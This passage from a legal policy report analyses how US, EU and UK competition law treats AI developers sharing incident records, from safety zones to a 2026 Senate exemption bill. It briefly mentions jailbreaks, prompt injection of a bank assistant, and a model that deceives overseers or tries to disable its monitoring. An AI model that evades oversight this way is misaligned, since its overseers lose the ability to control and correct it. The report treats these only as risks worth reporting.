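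Deployers can also reveal competitively sensitive information when they report incidents. If a bank reports that its AI system rejected good borrowers and includes the minimum score it requires, rivals could use that number to align their lending policies with the bank's. The bank can instead report that the system scored these applicants about 10% too low, without giving the minimum.

Unreleased capabilities are the hardest field to handle, because early notice of a dangerous one may be the most valuable warning a developer can give. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already face this problem, since their agreement covers "capabilities of concern". When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason. Developers could limit such warnings to safety staff who have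 no say in pricing or launches, as merging companies let only a separate "clean team" see sensitive data. This is harder in a small laboratory, where the same few people may work on both safety and the launch.

### Six firms and the former safety zone

For almost thirty years, firms had a rule of thumb for exchanging data, which came from 1990s guidance for the health care industry. In that guidance, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages that met certain conditions. Lawyers in other industries used this "safety zone" too. The table shows how its conditions apply to a pool of six firms.

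| Condition | Quarterly statistics | A single incident record |
|---|---|---|
| A third party manages the exchange | Met, if the utility is independent | Met, if the utility is independent |
| The data are more than three months old | Met, if the utility waits | Failed, if the warning is to be useful |
| At least five firms contribute to each figure | Met, if no more than one firm is missing | Failed, because one firm wrote it |
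| No firm supplies more than 25% of a figure | Depends on the firms | Failed, because one firm supplies everything |
| Nobody can tell which firm the data came from | Possible, but hard with six firms | Often failed |

Suppose the six firms report 12, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 2 incidents in a quarter. The largest contributor supplies 40% of the total, so the pool fails the 25% test. The utility could instead calculate each firm's failures per million uses and publish the plain average of the six rates. Each firm would then count for 16.7% of the average, and the pool would pass. If one firm has nothing to report on that system, the other five count for 20% each and the pool still passes. If two have nothing to report, the pool fails because only four firms remain.

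Individual warnings could never have qualified for the safety zone, but it concerned prices and costs, which most incident records can leave out, and an exchange outside it was not automatically illegal. The same guidance was less strict about medical information. For example, doctors and hospitals could jointly give insurers medical data that helped them judge the quality of treatment. Such data is closer to an incident record than a wage survey is.

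Both agencies have withdrawn this guidance, the Justice Department in February 2023 and the FTC that July. The department considered the old statements too permissive about information sharing, and one of its senior officials pointed out that modern software can be used to draw conclusions from data that once looked old or anonymous. A pool can still use the conditions as a minimum for its statistics, but the agencies no longer promise anything to pools that meet them.

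### Keeping rivals out

A pool can also break the law by excluding a competitor. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, had rules that let members make it hard for a local rival to join and barred members from selling news to outsiders. The Supreme Court struck these rules down in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The agency could still reject applicants, but not to protect a member from competition.

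*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave pools more freedom to exclude firms. A buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled a member without an explanation or a hearing. The Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. It also said that the lack of a hearing did not settle the question. An incident pool should still explain its refusals, because a written reason that applies to everyone is good evidence that the members weren't trying to hurt a rival.

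Requiring firms to contribute before they receive detailed records is easier to justify than the newspapers' rules, because any firm can meet the requirement and it discourages free-riding. But if the utility became the only practical source of warnings about a widely used model, a firm without access would find it hard to compete. The free urgent warnings recommended earlier would then also reduce the antitrust risk.

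The most prominent recent dispute over exclusion concerns Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview before any public release, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project could violate Section 1 in two ways. The partners exchange technical data and best practices in private, which might align their behaviour. They can also secure their products before their rivals can, which gives Google's browser an advantage over other browsers and CrowdStrike one over smaller security firms.

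Singh thinks a court could even treat the exclusion as illegal per se. She also finds it unclear how Anthropic decided which companies run critical infrastructure, since it left out Meta and Oracle. She accepts that the security risks are real, but recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and that the large-scale harm it feared never came. She wants the companies to ask the Justice Department for a formal view, which could limit how long the exclusivity lasts and what the partners may do with the model.

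Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company acting alone may generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Section 1 would apply if Google or another partner had helped to decide who stayed out, but Singh offers no evidence of that. The early access also benefits everyone who uses a browser, because they are safer if its maker repairs it before criminals get a similar model. Software flaws are also very different from the prices and wages in the older cases.

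This reply makes per se illegality unlikely, but it doesn't fully answer Singh's points about selection and duration. Keeping the model from criminals is a good reason to limit access, but not to exclude a small browser maker that can guard the model as well as Google can. An incident pool that restricts working jailbreaks to certain members should likewise choose those members by how much they need the jailbreaks and how well they can secure them.

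### From sharing facts to agreeing on conduct

Each of the four banks that lost money through version 4.3 of the fraud model can decide on its own to stop using it. But if they agree not to use it until the supplier lowers its price, they have organised the kind of boycott that FS-ISAC's rules forbid. Agreeing to wait until the supplier repairs the fault is also an agreement among rivals about what to buy, even if it sounds more responsible.

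The utility can give advice as long as members remain free to ignore it. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), eye surgeons sued a medical association that had called an operation for short-sightedness experimental. The appeals court ruled for the association because it had stated an opinion and not stopped anyone from performing the operation. An honest warning that version 4.3 misses fraud, with a test members can run, should be similarly safe. Expelling members who keep using 4.3 would be much riskier.

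Members also need to be careful about agreeing to withhold information. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said they were protecting patients from poor decisions, but the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's finding against them. A pool can forbid members to reveal each other's records, but it shouldn't stop a developer from telling its own customers about its own faults, because developers can compete by being frank about them.

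Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts incident sharing among the useful forms of cooperation between AI developers, and notes that even an unfounded fear of an antitrust case may deter them. Besides the exchange of sensitive information, he examines price fixing, restrictions on output and the division of markets. Two developers could start to divide a market innocently, by agreeing that one will test for biological risks and the other for cyber risks to avoid duplicating work. This becomes a problem if they then stop competing for customers, with one selling to laboratories and the other to security companies.

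Restrictions on output are the more immediate danger. Under a coordinated pause, a developer whose model fails a safety test would tell its rivals, and all of them would stop developing similar models until they had dealt with the risk. The first step is incident sharing, and the second is an agreement to produce less. Felstead considers such a pause perhaps the most useful safety measure available, but easy to construe as the kind of restriction that the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. He returned to the problem in June 2026, after the Anthropic Institute had called for a slowdown, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

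Developers can't count on safety as a defence for such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because the rule of reason doesn't allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful, which only Congress can decide.

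This ruling is a much bigger problem for an agreement to pause development than for an incident pool. Members of a pool can argue that shared records improve competition by helping each of them make a better product. Developers who agree to slow down because racing is dangerous are making the engineers' argument. That may be a very good argument for a new law, and AI may be much more dangerous than cheap buildings, but the Court's rule doesn't depend on how serious the danger is.

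Technical cooperation has led to antitrust accusations before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would reduce it. The carmakers had shared research and patents for years, supposedly to solve the problem faster. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

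Four subscribers to AI services made a similar accusation on 18 September 2026 in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a case before a federal court in northern California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of their models. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

Most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as the proposal for the alleged slowdown. About an hour later, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed and, the plaintiffs say, committed his company to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company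 representatives had met regularly since July.

Public statements can amount to an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema company sent film distributors a letter naming all its recipients and asking them to impose the same terms on other cinemas. They did, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had discussed it with each other. The AI plaintiffs will have to show that the companies did something similar. Musk endorsed an opinion in three words but promised nothing. Altman's alleged commitment is stronger evidence because it concerns what his company would do.

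The plaintiffs also use the companies' remarks about antitrust law against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without waiting as proof of intent. The inference from the request is weak, since a careful company might ask for a waiver because the law is unclear. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company requesting an exemption or slowing down on its own.

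The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because no price has gone up. They say subscribers pay the same for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. If a $20 monthly subscription were worth 10% less than it should be, each subscriber would lose $2 a month. For a million subscribers, the loss would be $24 million a year, and tripled damages would be $72 million. The 10% would be hard to prove because nobody can observe the models that faster competition would have produced. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement was too recent to have affected products yet.

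When Levine updated his account on 3 October, the companies had not responded and the court had not ruled on any of the claims. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December 2026.

The published accounts of the case don't mention any exchange of incident records. But if the same companies ran an incident pool, lawyers in a case like this would ask for its minutes and messages, and a conversation that moved from a fault to a launch date could become their best evidence. Members can reduce this risk by sending engineers to meetings instead of the executives who plan releases, keeping to a written agenda, and having an antitrust lawyer present who can stop the discussion.

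## How EU and UK competition law treats a shared database

A shared database that complies with US antitrust law may still break European law, which covers conduct that affects competition in Europe wherever the firms are based. The main EU rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" (coordination without a formal agreement) if they may affect trade between EU countries and have the object or effect of restricting competition. A prohibited agreement is void, and the European Commission can fine each firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

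### Object, effect and exemption

An agreement restricts competition by object if it is harmful by its nature, as price-fixing is. A competition authority then doesn't have to prove any effect on the market. In other cases, the authority has to show that the agreement makes, or is likely to make, prices, output, quality, variety or innovation appreciably worse than they would have been without it.

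This resembles the American split between per se illegality and the rule of reason. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) point out that European law has no rule of reason at this stage. Strong, well-documented benefits can cast doubt on whether an exchange is harmful by nature. Weighing benefits against harms comes later, under Article 101(3), where the firms must prove all of the following:

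1. The agreement improves products or their distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Its restrictions are indispensable to those gains.
3. Consumers receive a fair share of the gains, at least enough to make up for the harm.
4. The firms can't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Suppose a pool saves its members €5 million a year in repairs but also weakens price competition, which costs customers €2 million. If the members pass on only €1 million of the savings, they fail the fair-share test, even though they gain more than their customers lose. Better quality counts as a gain, so safer products would help the members' case.

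The burden of proof matters most for indispensability. In Europe, the firms have to show that they couldn't have achieved the same benefit with less harm, whereas in the US the plaintiff has to show that they could have.

### Which information worries the Commission

The Commission's list of commercially sensitive information includes prices, costs, capacity, customers, market shares and plans to enter or leave a market. Discussing technical questions that concern a whole industry, such as health and safety, is usually harmless. Firms can generally discuss whether a piece of equipment is suitable, but not one company's plans to adopt it. Similarly, a bank can report that version 4.3 of a fraud model misses certain payments, but shouldn't add that it will change supplier in June.

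A pool can't rely on its records being technical, though, because the Commission's examples are of non-confidential matters and most incident records are confidential. Technical talks can also end in a cartel. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million over meetings with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the others. The meetings were about cleaning diesel exhaust, and the carmakers had assured each other that none would clean it more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers who tell each other how thoroughly they will test their next models run a similar risk, because each learns how little testing it can do without falling behind the others.

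Older data are safer to share, but the Commission sets no fixed age limit. In past cases it treated company data more than a year old as historical. It also suggests that data count as historical once their age is several times the length of the industry's usual contracts or pricing cycles. If banks sign one-year contracts with AI suppliers, last year's prices may still be too recent to share.

When firms need to exchange sensitive information, the European Commission expects them to collect no more than they need and to restrict who sees it, for example by using an independent trustee or a clean team. Members of a data pool should in principle see only their own data and combined figures for everyone else. An incident utility can follow this rule for losses and exposure but not for warnings, because each warning describes a failure at one firm. It therefore has to remove the sensitive facts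 from the warning itself.

AI firms could follow one of the Commission's examples if a failure spread so fast that they had to discuss how much capacity they had lost. In the example, medicine makers facing shortages pool data on stocks and capacity through a consultant, and only the consultant sees the sensitive figures. Every maker of the product can join, the participants document their contacts, and the exchange ends when the shortage does.

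Receiving information can be as risky as sending it. Authorities presume that a firm uses what a rival tells it, unless the firm objects openly or reports the disclosure. If a developer puts a launch date in a record that goes to five competitors, all five face this presumption, even if none asked for the date. Each should object in writing, and the utility should withdraw the record. The utility could also be liable if it knowingly helped its members collude. In 2015 the European Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised cartel meetings but sold none of the products involved.

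### The Spanish register of borrowers

The closest precedent for a lawful database is a credit register. In 1998 Asnef-Equifax, a company linked to Spain's association of financial institutions, asked for permission to run one. Lenders would share records of unpaid debts, insolvencies, outstanding loans and guarantees. The Spanish central bank already ran a similar register, but it covered only loans above a minimum size.

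Spain's competition tribunal approved the plan for five years, against the advice of the country's competition service. The tribunal required the register to admit all financial institutions on equal terms, for a fee, and not to reveal information about the lenders. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the approval in court, arguing that the banks would share business secrets and all react to an applicant in the same way. A lower court annulled the approval, and Spain's Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice for guidance. The court answered in *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 23 November 2006* (2006), usually called *Asnef-Equifax*.

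The judges found that such a register does not restrict competition by object, because it helps lenders predict who will repay. Suppose 5 of every 100 borrowers will default and a bank can't tell which. It must charge all 100 for the expected losses, so reliable borrowers pay for the others. With the register, it can charge reliable borrowers less. They can also switch banks more easily, and new lenders can enter the market, because a borrower's old bank is no longer the only one that knows the borrower's history.

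The register might still restrict competition by effect. The European Court of Justice held that it would not, in principle, if three conditions were met:

- The market is not highly concentrated.
- Nobody can identify the lenders, directly or indirectly.
- All lenders can use the register on non-discriminatory terms, in practice as well as on paper.

Under these conditions, a bank learns more from the register about whether an applicant will default, but not about how its rivals will compete. The judges refused to infer from the exchange alone that banks would jointly boycott certain borrowers. They accepted that some applicants might pay more or be refused a loan, but any exemption the register needed would depend on its effect on consumers as a whole. They left the Spanish court to check whether the market was fragmented.

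### The conditions applied to AI incidents

Like the Spanish register, an incident utility records risks rather than rivals' prices. It is less clear whether the utility would meet the Court's three conditions.

**Concentration.** Lending markets are often national, so if five banks make most of the loans to small businesses in one country, that market is concentrated even if the utility has sixty members overall. Six AI developers would find it harder to show that their market is fragmented. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are investigating the risk of monopolies in key parts of the AI industry. Concentration doesn't make the exchange illegal, but the members can't rely on the Court's general approval and have to show what their records reveal.

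**Anonymity.** The Spanish register could easily keep lenders anonymous because its entries described borrowers, whereas an incident record describes the contributor's own system. The earlier safeguard of at least five plausible senders would help banks, but it can't help six developers if the record names the model. The developers' best argument is that the Court wanted anonymity to protect lenders' market position and commercial strategy, and a jailbreak report reveals neither. This argument seems reasonable but is untested.

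*Asnef-Equifax* requires that every firm active in the field have equal access to a shared database. The Commission enforces open access, though founders who pay for a database may not want to admit their rivals. In 2021 it accused Insurance Ireland, an association of insurers, of restricting competition by the way it ran Insurance Link, a shared claims database. According to the Commission, the participants had 98% of the relevant market. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU accepts pledges on insurance-data system* (2022) reports that the association then agreed to binding commitments on fair access. A notice on Wired-Gov adds that rejected applicants can appeal to an independent body, that fees must reflect costs and use, and that the commitments last ten years.

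A shared AI incident database should adopt similar rules from the start. The Commission allows shared databases to charge a fair fee and require contributions, so this one could have a rule like ORX's. However, a long delay in admitting a competitor can do as much harm as a refusal.

### When the exchange alone breaks the law

In June 2001, the five companies that ran mobile phone networks in the Netherlands met and discussed cutting the commission they paid to dealers. The European Court of Justice ruled in *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009) that an exchange has an anti-competitive object if it can remove uncertainty about what rivals intend to do. A single meeting can be enough, and the authority doesn't have to show a direct effect on consumer prices.

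The European Court of Justice applied this reasoning to banks in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-298/22* (2024), known as *Banco BPN*. Between 2002 and 2013, fourteen banks in Portugal exchanged information every month about home loans, consumer credit and business loans. They shared current and planned credit spreads (the margin a bank adds to its own cost of borrowing), the risk variables behind those spreads, and how much each had lent in the previous month. The Portuguese authority fined them €225 million without alleging that they had agreed on prices.

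The Court held that an exchange can restrict competition by object even without such an agreement, and left the Portuguese court to decide whether this exchange did. A Lisbon appeal court later found that the time limit for punishing the banks had passed, but the Court's interpretation still binds courts throughout the EU.

| | *Asnef-Equifax* | *Banco BPN* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Borrowers' debts and repayments | Banks' own terms and lending volumes |
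| Future plans | None | Planned changes to spreads |
| Identity of the banks | Hidden | Figures for each bank |
| Market | Assumed to be fragmented | Six banks held 83% of banking assets |
| Restriction by object | No | Possible |

A normal incident record is much closer to the Spanish register, but two of its fields could contain information like that shared in the Portuguese exchange. If banks report exactly how many loan applications their AI systems processed last month, they reveal something close to lending volumes. If a bank explains a faulty credit decision by listing how much weight its model gives to income and savings, it reveals its risk variables. Banks could avoid this by giving volumes only as a range, as recommended earlier, and describing the error without the weights.

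The law firm Noerr, in *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025), complains that the ruling creates more uncertainty for companies. The complaint is reasonable, because the Court counts information as strategic if it reveals a rival's strategy once combined with facts already known, and a contributor can't know everything its rivals know. But the ruling concerned loan terms, and Wingerter (2024), in *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung*, stresses that the exchange took place in concentrated markets that were hard to enter. The ruling would be hard to apply to a warning that a chatbot confuses dates.

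### UK rules after Brexit

Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 is the UK's version of Article 101 and has very similar conditions for exemption. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it. According to Mondaq's *New EC Draft HBERs And UK Draft Horizontal Guidelines Shape Horizontal Agreements*, the CMA consulted on draft guidance in January 2023. It published the final version that August. ICLA UK, a group of in-house competition lawyers, welcomed how closely the draft followed the Commission's. A pool can therefore use much the same safeguards in the EU and the UK, though it still needs separate legal advice for each.

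British courts must generally follow the EU court's competition rulings from before 2021, which include *Asnef-Equifax* and *T-Mobile*. They may consider the later ruling in *Banco BPN* but don't have to follow it. The CMA also punishes exchanges outside any formal scheme. In February 2025 it fined four banks just over £100 million in total because traders had shared sensitive information about UK government bonds in private online chats. An incident utility should provide an official channel for urgent questions so that engineers at rival firms don't start their own chat groups.

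### Asking the authorities first

Firms normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, but under a notice revised in 2022, the Commission can issue a guidance letter on a new or unresolved question if the answer would be useful to others. In July 2025 it sent letters on port operators' plan to buy electric equipment together and carmakers' plan to negotiate patent licences as a group. An AI incident utility seems a good candidate for a letter, because its legal position is unclear and many firms could copy it.

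To get a guidance letter from the Commission, the database's founders would need a specific plan, with a list of fields, access rules and market shares, because the Commission doesn't answer hypothetical questions. The letter would not bind courts or national authorities, and the Commission could revise its view if the facts changed.

The CMA can publish a short-form opinion on a planned agreement that raises new questions of wider interest. It offers more help to firms that cooperate on environmental goals. They can discuss their plans with it informally, and it generally won't fine them if they follow its advice. A similar policy for AI safety would help small pools that can't afford a long legal review.

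### What EU leaders said in September 2026

The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, gave little encouragement to AI companies that want to compete less. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported her argument that competition between them reduces risk, and her concerns about the need to regulate them. A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. On 14 September, RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) had reported Ribera's view that the EU must keep its rules for big technology companies and AI even if this causes conflict with other countries.

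Two days later Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sounded more open to cooperation. She said the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace the development of the most advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*.

The two positions are compatible if officials set the pace by law, but they conflict if developers agree on the pace among themselves, because official encouragement is no defence under Article 101. Conduct falls outside the prohibition only if a law requires it or leaves firms no room to compete. Incident sharing fits both positions more easily, since developers can learn from each other's failures and still compete to build the safest model.

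### Where American and European law differ

A scheme that is lawful in the United States could still break EU law. If firms exchange future plans without agreeing on prices, an American plaintiff will usually have to prove harm under the rule of reason, while a European authority may treat the exchange as a restriction by object. In the United States, a firm that receives a rival's launch date unasked hasn't necessarily agreed to anything, but in Europe it should object at once. American law also gives a pool without market power more freedom to choose its members. An antitrust exemption passed by Congress would not protect the same firms in the EU or the UK.

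A scheme that is lawful in the EU could still violate US antitrust law, and a letter from the Commission would not stop American customers from suing for triple damages. Safety arguments may count for more in Europe. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine makers with more than 90% of the European market to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. It found that the electricity savings and environmental benefits justified the loss of choice, and that the makers still competed on price and quality.

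AI developers could cite that decision if they agreed to withdraw a model with a dangerous fault. They would have to prove that they needed a joint agreement and that customers would benefit. Both points would be much harder to prove for a general slowdown. In the United States, the ruling against the engineers' ban on price competition would prevent them from arguing that competition itself had become too dangerous.

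## Legal protection for sharing and the dispute over an antitrust exemption

Firms that pool incident records in the United States can already get some protection from antitrust law. They can rely on general guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, ask either agency about a specific plan, or use one of three statutes. Guidance covers only how the enforcers will treat firms, so it doesn't prevent a customer from suing for triple damages. The statutes also bind courts and private plaintiffs, but each covers only part of what an AI incident pool would do.

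| Route | Protects against | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 policy statement | Action by federal enforcers, in practice | None | Concerns only cyber threats |
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | Action by the agency that wrote it, in practice | Often months | Applies only to the plan described |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Per se illegality and triple damages | A filing within 90 days of signing | Requires a written agreement |
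| Defense Production Act agreement | Federal and state antitrust claims | Months | Requires a government sponsor |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Antitrust claims and some other lawsuits | None | Concerns only cyber threats, and keeps expiring |

### What the enforcers can promise

Companies used to hesitate to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that the Justice Department and the FTC responded in April 2014 with a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Most of an AI incident record is as technical as a cyber threat indicator, so firms that share these records could cite the statement by analogy. But the statement concerns cyber threats, and many AI failures involve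 no attacker.

A firm with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. In October 2014 the department sent a business review letter to CyberPoint, a security company planning a platform called TruSTAR, where members would share reports of attacks and ways to stop them. CyberPoint had said the exchange would exclude prices, costs and output, and the department replied that it had no plans to sue. An AI incident utility could describe itself similarly and attach its list of fields and its access rules.

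Letters and opinions often take months, according to Just Security. The agencies can move faster, and in March 2020 they promised to answer COVID-19 requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The founders of a permanent pool can probably wait several months, because they need time to write their rules anyway, and one letter can cover every later record that follows those rules. But an answer that takes months would come too late for a developer that finds a dangerous jailbreak and wants to call its rivals the next day.

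The department can also change its position, and its letter doesn't stop a customer or a state from suing. But a plaintiff will find it harder to argue that an exchange is obviously illegal after the department has examined the plan and found no reason to object.

### The withdrawn guidelines and their replacement

Until December 2024, firms could also consult the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that the two agencies had issued in 2000. These explained how enforcers analyse joint research, joint buying and other kinds of cooperation. The guidelines had their own safety zone, under which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them, after a 3–2 vote at the FTC.

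Just Security argues that the withdrawal left AI developers more uncertain. The largest developers probably lost little, since their combined market share is almost certainly too large to have qualified for the safety zone, though a group of sixty small banks might have qualified. But every firm lost an official explanation that its lawyers could cite when asked whether a plan was legally safe.

In 2026 the agencies asked the public for comments on new guidelines. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others urged the agencies to cover AI security. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts, including former senior enforcers, what the update should contain (*The Prompt*, 2026). Several wanted the agencies to restore safety zones. One asked them to revive the old health care rules on exchanging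 data. Another thought general standards would be enough, without fixed numbers.

Fixed numbers would help a pool with its quarterly statistics but not with its warnings. For warnings, the agencies could publish an example of an acceptable incident record, which would take them little work and would help small firms that can't pay for a long legal opinion. The agencies had issued nothing on AI security when Just Security's article appeared, some time after late July, and experts were still asking for guidance in November.

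### Two statutes for joint projects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint ventures two advantages. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff can't win by calling the venture illegal per se. And if the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement, anyone who later sues over the conduct they described can recover only actual damages. A customer who lost $10 million would get $10 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of $30 million plus costs.

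The Act covers ventures that collect, exchange and analyse "research or production information", which describes an incident pool fairly well. It doesn't cover exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices that the venture doesn't reasonably need. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has filed notices under the Act. Just Security describes the Act as generally unavailable for AI security work, because researchers at rival companies need to talk quickly and without a formal contract. That objection applies to a phone call between two laboratories, but not to an incident utility, which has a membership contract from the start. However, the government would publish the members' names and the venture's aims, and no court has decided whether failures of AI systems in everyday use count as production information.

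The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection but is harder to use. Under section 708, the government can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, and participants get a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In 2020 the federal emergency agency, FEMA, used section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August. Governments usually move more slowly, but that is still a long delay in an emergency.

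AI developers could use such an agreement to respond together to the theft of their models, but a bank would struggle to argue that a chatbot quoting wrong interest rates threatens national defence. Officials also supervise what companies do under these agreements, and the telecom companies that founded C2 ISAC had found that people share less when officials are present.

The most practical combination for a pool of banks is a business review letter, which makes a government case unlikely, and a filing under the research Act, which limits what private plaintiffs can win.

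### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 Act, the law behind AIS, already gives companies most of the legal protection an incident pool would need, but only for cyber threats. Companies can share signs of a threat, defenses against it and help in responding to it without violating antitrust law. This covers sharing with each other as well as with the government (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The Act also blocks some other lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Information that companies give the government under the Act is exempt from freedom of information requests and keeps its legal privilege. In return, companies must remove personal data that they know to be unrelated to the threat. The Act doesn't permit them to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

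Most AI failures fall outside the Act because it defines a threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its data. Hijacking a bank's AI assistant with hidden instructions meets this definition, and so does stealing a model's weights. A credit model's misjudgement of self-employed applicants doesn't, because nobody has made an unauthorised effort to harm the system or its data.

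Distillation is a borderline case. A foreign laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names and sends a model millions of queries is arguably attacking the system. But the Act excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service, and a plaintiff could argue that the laboratory did only that. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence, told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that he would still like Congress to add distillation. Just Security takes the stricter view that the Act doesn't cover current AI risks, and a cautious lawyer will probably agree until a court decides.

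The Act's protections had also lapsed twice by late November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In one lapse, they ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress didn't restore them until 12 November. The latest extension, to 11 December 2026, was part of a stopgap funding bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The House passed the bill by 370 votes to 48 and the president signed it, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

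On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government through 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again. The bill had not become law when *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) described it. The protections will lapse again after 11 December unless Congress extends the Act first.

The Act's own terms continue to protect a company for threat indicators it shared before a lapse. Sharing during a lapse is protected under the Act only if Congress restores the protection retroactively, as one proposed renewal would have done for the 2025 lapse. Pools that rely on the Act should therefore record the date of every exchange and decide in advance what members may still share during a lapse.

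Members of both parties support a long renewal of the Act, and industry groups want one that lasts until 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on government pressure on social media companies. The Democrats take over the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of a ten-year extension, to lead the committee. A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027, if the Act doesn't lapse again before then.

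### The 2026 bill, clause by clause

In July 2026, members of both parties proposed a similar law for AI. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, antitrust law would not bar companies from exchanging information and assistance about certain AI security risks, or from agreeing to delay or limit AI development or releases to reduce those risks. The exemption would also cover most state antitrust law, because the bill borrows its definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 Act.

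The bill covers six risks:

1. Theft, distillation, development or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
3. Disruption of critical infrastructure that is likely to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
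4. A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system, for example because it deceives them.
5. AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. Weakness to unauthorised access, if it creates a substantial risk of any of the above or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill refers to AI's "potential" to do these things, so companies could share near misses as well as incidents. For example, a developer could share information about a model's attempt to disable its monitoring even if the attempt failed.

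**Exclusive purpose.** Companies must act only to deal with one of these risks, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose, without defining "insubstantial". Suppose a developer sends its rivals ten pages about a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, and one line gives the launch date of the model that will fix it. A plaintiff would say that the launch date was the part the rivals wanted.

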